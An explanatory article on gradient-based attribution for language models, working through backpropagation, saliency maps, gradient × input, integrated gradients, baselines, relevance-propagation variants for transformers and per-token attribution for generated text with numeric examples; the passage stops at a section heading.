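# Gradient-based attribution in language models: explaining behaviour and steering it

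## What does a gradient say about a language model's output?

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network's input or internal computation contributed to a particular output. They use the derivative of the output with respect to each part, which is the rate at which the output would change if that part changed slightly. For a language model, the result is usually a list of numbers over the prompt. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes it as one score per input position, with a sign if the method separates tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. Researchers use these scores to explain outputs, and they use the same derivatives to decide what to change inside a model so that it behaves differently.

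An input with d features has d unknown scores but only one prediction to constrain them. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, infinitely many lists of scores are therefore consistent with that prediction. "Importance" also has no agreed mathematical definition. A derivative does have an exact meaning, and much of the trouble with attribution scores comes from reading more into the derivative than it means.

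### From a prompt to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. From here on, the model works only with vectors, which have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

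*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the description most researchers now use of how a transformer processes token embeddings. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the embedding at that position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers at that position.

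A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and adds to the stream a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. The feed-forward block (also called the MLP) handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix. Before each block, modern models also normalise the vector to a standard scale. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the update for one layer, which in simplified notation is:

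X_mid = X + Attention(Norm(X))

X_new = X_mid + FeedForward(Norm(X_mid))

Any number or vector that the model computes along the way, while it processes a particular text, is an activation.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and the model chooses the next token, ideally "Paris", from that distribution.

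Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit for "Paris" splits into separate terms. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the last token's own embedding (leaving aside the final normalisation). Each term covers only a component's direct effect on the logit. A head in layer 2 also changes the input to every later block, and those indirect effects appear in other components' terms. The derivative of the logit with respect to the head's output includes both the direct and indirect effects.

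### The backward pass

Computing a gradient requires a single number to differentiate, called the target. In the example, the target could be the logit of "Paris", its probability, or the logarithm of its probability, and each gives a different gradient. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the gradient of a near-certain probability can be tiny even when the gradient of the logit is not. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the value of one logit is meaningful only relative to the others.

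Developers compute gradients constantly during training, where the target is a loss that measures the model's error and the derivatives of interest are those for the weights. Attribution usually runs the same machinery from a different starting point. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) makes the point in passing: the backward pass starts from the prediction, not from the loss. The weights stay fixed, and the derivatives of interest are those for the embeddings and activations. (A token is an entry in a list and has no derivative. Its embedding does.)

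The machinery is backpropagation, and Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through a case small enough to follow by hand. The function is

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes the intermediate values and stores them: the logarithm is 0.693, the product is 10, the sine is −0.959, and y is 11.652. The backward pass starts at y, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and applies the chain rule one operation at a time in the direction of the inputs. The product enters y with a plus sign, so its derivative is 1. The sine enters with a minus sign, so its derivative is −1. Now x₂ affects y by two routes. Through the product the rate is x₁, which is 2, and through the sine it is −cos(5), which is −0.284. The derivative for x₂ is the sum, 1.716. For x₁ the routes contribute 5 and 0.5, and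 the derivative is 5.5.

On its way to the inputs, the backward pass also computes the derivative for every intermediate value, which in a transformer means the residual stream vectors, head outputs and neurons. One backward pass from the logit of "Paris" therefore gives a gradient for every embedding and activation in the model, and each gradient includes the effect of all the paths from that point to the output.

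The alternative to the backward pass is to nudge each input number in turn and rerun the model. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,000-entry embeddings has four million input numbers, so this would take four million and one runs, and the result would still have an error that depends on the size of the nudge. The backward pass takes a small multiple of the computation of one forward run, however many inputs there are. Baydin and colleagues put the multiple below six and typically at two to three, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about four to five. When Baydin and colleagues timed both methods on a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula itself, and nudging took 28.6 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass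 until the backward pass has used them.

People use gradients largely because they take little computation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which injected concepts into a model's activations, computed gradient attributions by token and layer for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs, and averaged them over 400 concepts. Doing the same by nudging would take far too much computation.

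### Small changes and large ones

Let a be an activation (or an embedding), f the target, and g the gradient of f at a, which is a vector of the same length as a. If a changes by a small vector d, then

f(a + d) ≈ f(a) + d · g

The dot product d · g multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It gives a first-order approximation of the change in the target, which nearly every method in the field uses at some point. The approximation implies that a small change at right angles to g has almost no effect on the target, and that among small changes of the same length, the one in the direction of g raises the target most.

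In the worked example, the gradient gives a good estimate for a small change in x₂ but a poor one for a large change. According to the gradient, moving x₂ from 5 to 5.1 should raise y by 0.172, and the actual increase is 0.167. Moving x₂ from 5 to 0 should lower y by 8.58, but the actual decrease is 10.96, because the gradient at 5 doesn't reflect how the sine bends between 5 and 0. The formula is exact at any distance for a straight-line function, but the more a function curves, the shorter the distance over which the formula holds.

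Transformers are nonlinear in the softmax inside attention, the feed-forward activation and the normalisation. The changes that people care about, such as deleting a word or replacing "France" with "Italy", are also seldom small changes to an embedding. In an extreme example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the function rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, so the gradient at the input is zero even though the input accounts for the entire rise. This is called saturation. One way to address it is to use integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral starting point to the input.

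### Sensitivity and contribution

Even where the approximation is perfect, a gradient measures only sensitivity, though people often read more into it. For example, the gradient of f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the point (1, 2) is (3, −2), so one more unit of x₁ would add 3 to f and one more unit of x₂ would subtract 2. Calculating how much each input contributed to the actual value of f requires multiplying each derivative by the difference between that input and a baseline, the value that stands for "nothing there". With a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and x₂ contributes −2 × 2 = −4, which sum to −1, the value of f.

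Sensitivity ranks x₁ above x₂, but contribution reverses the order. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same reversal with an investor who puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the derivatives and pick the second investment. But the contributions explain where the final $115,000 came from, with $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores local and contribution scores global, and argue that an explanation usually calls for global scores. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) keeps this distinction and adds that local scores should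 not be compared with global ones.

Contributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of zero, x₁ equals its baseline value and contributes nothing, while x₂ still contributes −4. The total matches the change in f from the baseline to the point, −1 − 3 = −4. Contributions stop adding up to this change when f is nonlinear. For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 5), the gradient is (5, 2), so each input contributes 10 against a zero baseline. The sum is 20, twice the true value, because each input gets full credit for a product that depends on both. This case is common in language models because attention multiplies activations together.

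A token's embedding has many entries, so its gradient has to be reduced to one number per token. The length of the gradient vector gives an unsigned sensitivity, while the dot product of the gradient with the embedding gives a signed contribution relative to a baseline of zero.

### History

The technique came to language from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a classifier's score for a class such as "dog". In a linear classifier, the weight on each pixel would measure its influence. Their classifier was highly nonlinear, so they took a first-order approximation of the score around the given photograph, treated the derivatives as weights, and displayed their magnitudes as an image called a saliency map. They credited a similar earlier technique to Baehrens and colleagues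 (2010). The maps picked out objects well enough that a procedure built on them, with no location labels in training, reached 46.4% error in a 2013 object-localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on locations.

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) was an early application of the method to text. It took the absolute derivative for every entry of every word's embedding. The models were small recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and predate the transformer. On "I hate the movie", three sentiment classifiers all had the highest saliency on "hate". On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of the three had saliency only on the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. Given the second clause alone, it confidently predicted "positive",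 so the first clause must have driven the negative classification. Li and colleagues suspected that first derivatives are too rough for highly nonlinear cases. The scores also measured sensitivity, which need not track contribution even in a linear model. Although this is one sentence and one small network, it is enough to show that saliency scores can miss the words behind a prediction.

### Ablation, patching, latents and steering

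An experiment on the input exposed the error. Researchers have a few standard ways of intervening on a model, which they use both to check attribution scores and to act on them.

**Ablation** means removing a token or an activation, or replacing it with a baseline, and measuring the effect on the output. For tokens, the method in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, is to measure how much the output's probability changes when one token is dropped from the full prompt or masked. This takes one extra run of the model per token. An activation can be replaced with zero, its average over other texts, or its value from one other text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can put the model in a state unlike any it reaches on natural input.

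**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. For example, one could run "The capital of Italy is", save the vector at "Italy" in some layer, and substitute it for the "France" vector during the original prompt. If the model now ranks "Rome" above "Paris", that vector carried the identity of the country. Each location requires a separate run, so researchers often use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect at many locations at once.

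Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to decompose a model's activations into many directions, each of which is an **SAE latent**. Only a few latents are active on any given text, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as politeness. A latent's strength is a number inside the computation, so it can have a gradient, and researchers can ablate it or increase it.

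To change a model's behaviour, one can add a **steering vector** to its activations while it runs. If the vector is v, the strength is s and the gradient of the target is g, the first-order approximation predicts that the target will change by about s(v · g). The additions needed to change what a model writes may be large, so experiments must test whether the prediction holds at those strengths.

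## How do the established methods turn gradients into scores?

The simplest attribution methods run one backward pass and reduce each token's gradient vector to a single number. Other methods average gradients over many inputs or change the backward pass. Scores for the same prompt can differ between methods in size, order and sign because the methods treat nonlinear functions differently.

### From a vector to a number

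Let e be a token's embedding and g the gradient of the target at that embedding. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use two versions of the gradient norm:

|g₁| + |g₂| + … (the L1 norm)

g₁² + g₂² + … (the squared L2 norm)

Gradient × input is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient:

e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … = e · g

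For an embedding of (2, 1) with a gradient of (3, −5), the gradient's L1 norm is 8, its squared L2 norm is 34, and gradient × input is 6 − 5 = 1. Each of these scores takes one forward and one backward pass to compute.

A norm measures only sensitivity and is never negative, so a token that lowers the logit of "Paris" can get the same score as a token that raises it. Gradient × input keeps the sign, but positive and negative entries can cancel. The score of 1 above is the sum of 6 and −5, and a token whose entries cancelled completely would score 0 even if the target were very sensitive to it.

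Gradient × input also estimates the effect of only one change, shrinking the embedding to zero. To estimate the effect of replacing "France" with "Italy", one would multiply the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings. The result can be large even when gradient × input is small.

A long word often spans several tokens. Both norms and gradient × input are sums over entries, so the word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. This isn't true of the unsquared L2 norm, which is the ordinary length of the gradient.

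### Noise and reference inputs

Saturation defeats all of these scores. The earlier example of it was the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which reaches 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so are the norm and gradient × input.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the score for entry i as the average of |∂f/∂xᵢ| at x + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. In the example, a noisy copy has a gradient of 1 if the noise takes it below x = 1, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1 this happens 16% of the time, so the score is 0.16. With σ = 0.5 the score is 0.02. The score therefore reflects the slope beyond the flat region only if the noise is wide enough to reach it, and the method does not specify how wide the noise should be.

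Without the absolute value, the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of f. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any blurred model. Both versions are still sensitivities, and computing either one takes one forward and one backward pass per noisy copy.

DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input, or baseline. It runs the network on both and records how much each internal value changes. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of the change in the function's output to the change in its input. In the example, with a reference of 0, 1 − x goes from 1 to −1 and max(0, 1 − x) goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1 / −2 = 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the multiplier for x is also 0.5. Multiplying it by the change in x gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full rise in the output.

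This is DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule. A more complicated rule, "RevealCancel", handles cases where positive and negative effects meet at the same function. DeepLIFT needs one extra forward pass for the reference and one backward pass.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG), which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, takes its average along a straight path. Let x be the input and x′ the baseline. As a number α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The score for entry i is

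IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average derivative along the path, and the factor in front is the distance that entry i moves. In the saturation example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

IG scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Over a very short stretch of the path, f changes by the sum of each entry's derivative times the small distance that entry moves. Adding these products along the path separately for each entry gives the IG scores, so together the scores equal the total change in f. This avoids the double counting that gradient × input produced for f = x₁x₂ at (2, 5). Along the path from a zero baseline, the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ average 2.5 and 1, so IG gives 2 × 2.5 = 5 to x₁ and 5 × 1 = 5 to x₂.

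In practice software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps and takes the gradient at the end of each step:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With five steps, IG takes the gradient in the saturation example at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average, 0.4, times the input, 2, gives a score of 0.8, when it should be 1. With 101 steps, the score is 0.99. With one step, IG takes the gradient only at the input itself, so with a zero baseline it is the same as gradient × input and gives 0.

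Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so IG with 300 steps takes about 300 times as much compute as gradient × input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but it used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because the network was highly nonlinear. The paper recommends adding up the scores, comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′), and using more steps if they disagree. This check takes little compute and is worth doing, though errors in individual scores can cancel in the total.

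### What the axioms settle

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies integrated gradients (IG) with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. It uses axioms because experiments couldn't distinguish a bad attribution method from a model that behaves oddly on altered inputs.

One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input differs from the baseline in a single entry and the outputs differ, that entry gets a nonzero score. The gradient violates this axiom in the saturation example. Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). It implies sensitivity, because when only one entry differs from the baseline, that entry must receive the whole change.

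Implementation invariance requires two networks that produce the same output for every input to get the same scores. A derivative depends only on the function, so gradients and IG satisfy this automatically. DeepLIFT doesn't. Writing ReLU(z) for max(0, z), the paper compares two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They compute the same function. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both output 1, and IG gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in either case. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Training could plausibly arrive at either version, and a user who wants to know which inputs drove the output would get a different answer for no good reason. (Someone studying the internal computation might want the scores to reflect it, so the axiom matters more for some purposes than for others.)

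The axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one. IG also satisfies linearity, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains with an ensemble: if the ensemble's output is a weighted sum of its members' outputs, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores. But every smooth path from the baseline to the input gives a method with these properties. For x₁x₂ at (2, 5), a path that raises x₁ and then x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and all 10 to x₂.

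The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averages over several paths can do this too. The Shapley method, for example, switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. If a function outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, then at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley method gives each input 0.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

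### Baselines for text

A black image is a natural baseline for a photograph, but text has no obvious equivalent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses an all-zero embedding. Its rationale is that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero itself should represent a word with no importance. For the translation network, it set every embedding to zero except those of the start-of-sentence and end-of-sentence markers. But no token has an all-zero embedding, so the model never saw this input in training.

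The baseline can instead be a real token. Padding tokens fill out short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, but developers normally block attention to them, and their embedding may have had little training. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends the mask token, because models such as BERT learn to treat it as a stand-in for a missing word. Most models that generate text one token at a time don't have a mask token.

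The baseline also determines what the scores add up to. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 14 for the full prompt, 6 with zero embeddings and 10 with padding. The scores then add up to 8 with the zero baseline and 4 with the padding baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output itself. That works for the probability of a class, but a single logit has no meaningful zero.

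A near-zero output isn't enough to make an input a good baseline either. If the baseline were a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that a classifier's score for "elephant" was zero, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration. One alternative, expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data.

Arras and colleagues left IG and SmoothGrad out of their comparison partly because users must choose IG's baseline and SmoothGrad's noise. Users ordinarily don't know the correct attribution, so they have no criterion for tuning either one. Reporting the scores under two or three baselines would at least show how much the scores depend on the baseline.

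### Paths between words

Embeddings are isolated points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that a straight line from the baseline to a word's embedding may pass through points far from any real word. Training does little to constrain what the model does at those points. The IG scores still add up to the right total, which depends only on the two ends of the line, but how that total is divided among the tokens depends on gradients at inputs that no text could produce.

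*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that bends towards real words. It requires only that each entry of the embedding move from its baseline value to its final value without reversing direction. Few real words satisfy this in every entry, so *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* constructs each point in several steps. It places evenly spaced points on the straight line, searches the vocabulary for the words nearest to each, picks the candidate with the most entries in the permitted range, and adjusts the remaining entries to fit. The adjusted point is closer to a word than the original point, but it usually isn't a word itself.

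*Sequential Integrated Gradients* criticizes ordinary IG for moving every word away from the baseline at once. Midway through, every embedding in the sentence lies between the baseline and the actual word. Replacing these intermediate embeddings with real words doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting sentence can mean something else. The sequential method scores one word at a time, moving it from the mask embedding to its actual embedding while keeping the rest of the sentence intact.

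This makes the gradients more realistic. But when only one word moves along the path, completeness requires the scores for the entries of its embedding to add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Summing those scores to get a single score for the word therefore estimates the result of an ordinary ablation, which one extra forward run would give exactly. The words' scores also no longer add up to the difference between the outputs for the full sentence and a fully masked one. For x₁x₂ at (2, 5), moving each input from zero while the other stays fixed at its given value gives each a score of 10. The scores total 20 although the output changes by only 10, which is the double counting that IG had removed.

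### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, starts with the output score, say a logit of 14, and treats it as 14 units of "relevance". It then moves backward through the network and divides each value's relevance among the values that produced it, under rules meant to keep the total at 14. When it reaches the embeddings, it adds up the relevance of each token's entries. LRP doesn't need a path, and it takes one forward and one backward pass.

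For a linear layer, the rule shares relevance in proportion to contribution. If output j is the sum of terms zᵢwᵢⱼ, where zᵢ is an input and wᵢⱼ a weight, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose two inputs contribute 8 and −3 to an output of 5, and that output has 10 units of relevance. The inputs receive 8/5 × 10 = 16 and −3/5 × 10 = −6, which add up to 10.

If the layer also adds a constant term, part of the score goes to the constant instead of the tokens, so the token scores add up to less or more than the logit. Arras and colleagues suggest testing an implementation by setting all of a model's constants to zero, since the token scores should then add up to exactly the logit.

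The division produces very large scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 8 and −7.9 and an output of 0.1, one unit of relevance becomes 80 and −79. The standard rule limits this by adding a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator, but some relevance is lost. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) reports the same problem where a transformer adds a block's output to the residual stream. Individual scores became very large while their total stayed constant, so the paper's version of LRP rescales the scores afterwards.

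Activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside feed-forward blocks, have one input and one output, so the identity rule gives the input the same relevance as the output. For ReLU, this agrees with gradient × input, but many language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU. At an input of 1, SiLU outputs 0.731 and has a slope of 0.928. If the output's contribution is 0.731, gradient × input gives the input a contribution of 0.928, whereas the identity rule gives it 0.731.

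The identity rule fixes only some kinds of saturation. It works for tanh(z), which levels off at 1 for large z. At z = 3, gradient × input gives 0.03, while the identity rule gives the full 0.995. The rule doesn't help in the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2. The max term there is 0, so the constant 1 supplies the whole output and receives all the relevance, and x gets 0, as it does under gradient × input.

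### Normalisation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where gradient × input loses relevance inside a transformer, and normalisation turned out to be the worst case. The LayerNorm operation subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation (with a tiny constant ε added to the variance for stability). Ali and colleagues proved that the fraction of relevance that survives the step is

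1 − variance / (ε + variance)

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about 0.001% survives.

Gradient × input gives the last residual stream vector as a whole a signed score close to zero, even though the model computes the logit of "Paris" from that vector. The score measures how the target responds when the vector grows or shrinks without changing direction. A transformer normalises the vector before it computes the logits, which removes that response. Doubling the vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the normalised result hardly changes.

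Ali and colleagues avoid the collapse by treating the standard deviation as a fixed number. The normalization then only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant, so the rule for linear layers applies. Arras and colleagues extend this approach to RMSNorm, a variant that Llama models use.

### Two treatments of attention

An attention head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position it can draw on, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of "value" vectors. It is difficult to divide relevance between the weight, which determines how strongly the head draws on a position, and the value, which carries the information.

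Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two tokens whose values, simplified to single numbers, are 5 and 10. The output is 4 + 2 = 6, and it has 6 units of relevance. Gradient × input would count each product twice, once for the weight and once for the value.

Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed. The weighted sum is then a linear layer, and the values receive 4 and 2. Later papers call this version CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". The scores add up to the correct total, but the queries and keys receive nothing. If the word "capital" matters because it leads a head to attend to "France", CP-LRP gives it no credit for that.

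Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the relevance of every product equally between its two factors. In the example the values receive 2 and 1, and the weights also receive 2 and 1. The weights' share then has to pass back through the softmax. If A is the list of attention weights and Z the list of matching scores, the rule is

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ × Σₖ R(Aₖ))

which is gradient × input for the softmax. Each matching score's relevance then splits equally between the query and the key.

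This step doesn't preserve the total. For example, matching scores of 1.39 and 0 produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The rule assigns the scores relevances of −0.55 and 0, so the total relevance changes from 3 to −0.55. Arras and colleagues justify the loss by arguing that a softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a constant term.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of the relevance rule. When all the matching scores are equal, the head spreads its attention evenly, and the rule can give credit to tokens whose removal would change almost nothing. When the scores are similar but large, removing one token can have a large effect that the slope of the softmax doesn't show.

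The equal split also violates implementation invariance. You et al. demonstrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the software computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12, half of the total, and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. IG from a zero baseline gives each number 8 with either grouping.

You et al. tested the problem on a small image classifier whose attention had no softmax, so the order of multiplication didn't affect the output. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, while the IG scores agreed perfectly. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents software from reordering them, so the experiment shows a weakness in the rule more than an error users would often meet. Faithfulness tests have given mixed results on whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP is better.

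### An altered backward pass

LRP looks very different from a gradient method, but one can run it as gradient × input with small changes to the backward pass. Define the relevance of any value z in the network as z times the gradient of the target at z. For a linear layer, the chain rule gives the gradient at input i as the sum of the weights wᵢⱼ times the gradients at the outputs. Multiplying by zᵢ, and writing each output gradient as Rⱼ / zⱼ, produces

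Rᵢ = zᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (Rⱼ / zⱼ)

This is the LRP rule for linear layers with ε set to zero. The software never divides by zⱼ, so it doesn't need ε.

The other rules require the software to treat certain quantities as constants on the way back. Deep learning libraries have a command for this, usually called "detach", which leaves the forward pass unchanged. Arras and colleagues prove the equivalence for each operation:

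| Operation | What the LRP rule does | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Shares relevance by contribution | None |
| Activation function | Gives the input the output's relevance | Treat the ratio of output to input as a constant |
| Normalisation | Applies the linear rule | Treat the standard deviation as a constant |
| Weight × value in CP-LRP | Gives everything to the value | Treat the attention weights as constants |
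| Products in AttnLRP | Gives half to each factor | Halve the gradient to each factor |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | Applies gradient × input | None |

The table also shows what a CP-LRP score means. With the attention weights, standard deviations and activation ratios frozen, the network is a linear function of its embeddings, and gradient × input is exact for a linear function. A token's score is therefore the amount by which the output would fall if we set the token's embedding to zero and kept the frozen quantities fixed. In the real model, removing the token would change all of those quantities. CP-LRP is exact for the simplified model, but how well it describes the real one depends on how large those changes would be.

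Arras and colleagues found this implementation of AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software, depending on the model and hardware. One pass also gives the relevance of every internal activation, and they suggest using these values instead of plain gradients to locate the components behind a behaviour. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same form for forecasting models and averages the absolute scores over many examples to estimate which inputs a forecast depends on.

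However, someone has to decide what to freeze in each new kind of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by attaching rules to the basic operations that the software records during the forward pass, such as additions and multiplications, instead of to whole layers. LRP is also patented and free only for personal and scientific use, according to the documentation of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP.

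### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs separate information about where each token is. Some models add a position vector to each embedding at the input. Many current ones, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP left out positional information. If the first layer receives the sum of an embedding and a position vector, part of the relevance belongs to the position. A method that scores only the embedding loses that part, so it no longer conserves the total relevance. In a task where the answer depends on word order, the lost part could matter most.

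PA-LRP treats each input as a token paired with its position. It applies the linear rule to position vectors added at the input. If an entry of the token embedding is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has 8 units of relevance, then 6 go to the token and 2 to the position.

Rotary encoding represents position as a matrix that multiplies the query or key, so PA-LRP applies AttnLRP's equal split and assigns half of the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. It does this separately in each layer and then adds up the results. The rotary rule can't be used with CP-LRP, which assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

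The argument about lost relevance is sound for LRP, which is meant to account for the whole logit, but it is weaker for IG when the baseline replaces only the token embeddings. The positions are then the same at both ends of the path, so the baseline output already includes their effect without the tokens, and IG scores only what the tokens add to that output.

The last step of PA-LRP can also break the conservation that the method was designed to restore. To produce one number per token, PA-LRP adds the token and position relevance but keeps only the positive entries. A token that lowers the logit therefore can't get a negative score, and the final scores needn't add up to the logit, even if every earlier step conserved the total.

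## How are tokens scored when the output is a generated text?

A sentiment classifier reads a review once and returns one score for each class. The attribution target is usually the logit of one class, as in Sarpong and Commey's notation, and each input token gets one attribution score. Generating an answer requires a series of such predictions. At each step, the software picks one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and adds it to the input for the next prediction. A 200-token answer therefore has 200 targets, each with one more input token than the last.

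The software often picks tokens by random sampling, so a token in the answer may not be the one the model ranked highest. Attribution can explain why the model gave that token its probability, but not why the random draw selected it.

### One row per generated token

Running an attribution method at every step produces a table with a row for each generated token and a column for each earlier token. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, give an example from a translation model that turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan". "Zijn" means "his", so the translation is wrong. These are the gradient × input scores for "zijn":

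| The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

"Teacher" has a low score, but "leraar", the masculine Dutch word that the model had just written, has a fairly high one. A table of only the English words would not show this. The English words total 0.44 and the earlier Dutch words 0.37, so nearly half of the listed score comes from text the model generated. "Her" has the highest score, though it should have led to a pronoun other than "zijn". Sarti and colleagues reduced each token's vector to its length, so the scores have no sign and can't show whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely.

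The common way to get one score per prompt token for a longer stretch of output is to add up the rows for that stretch and ignore the columns for generated text. This requires first deciding what each row should explain.

### Why "barking" and not "crying"?

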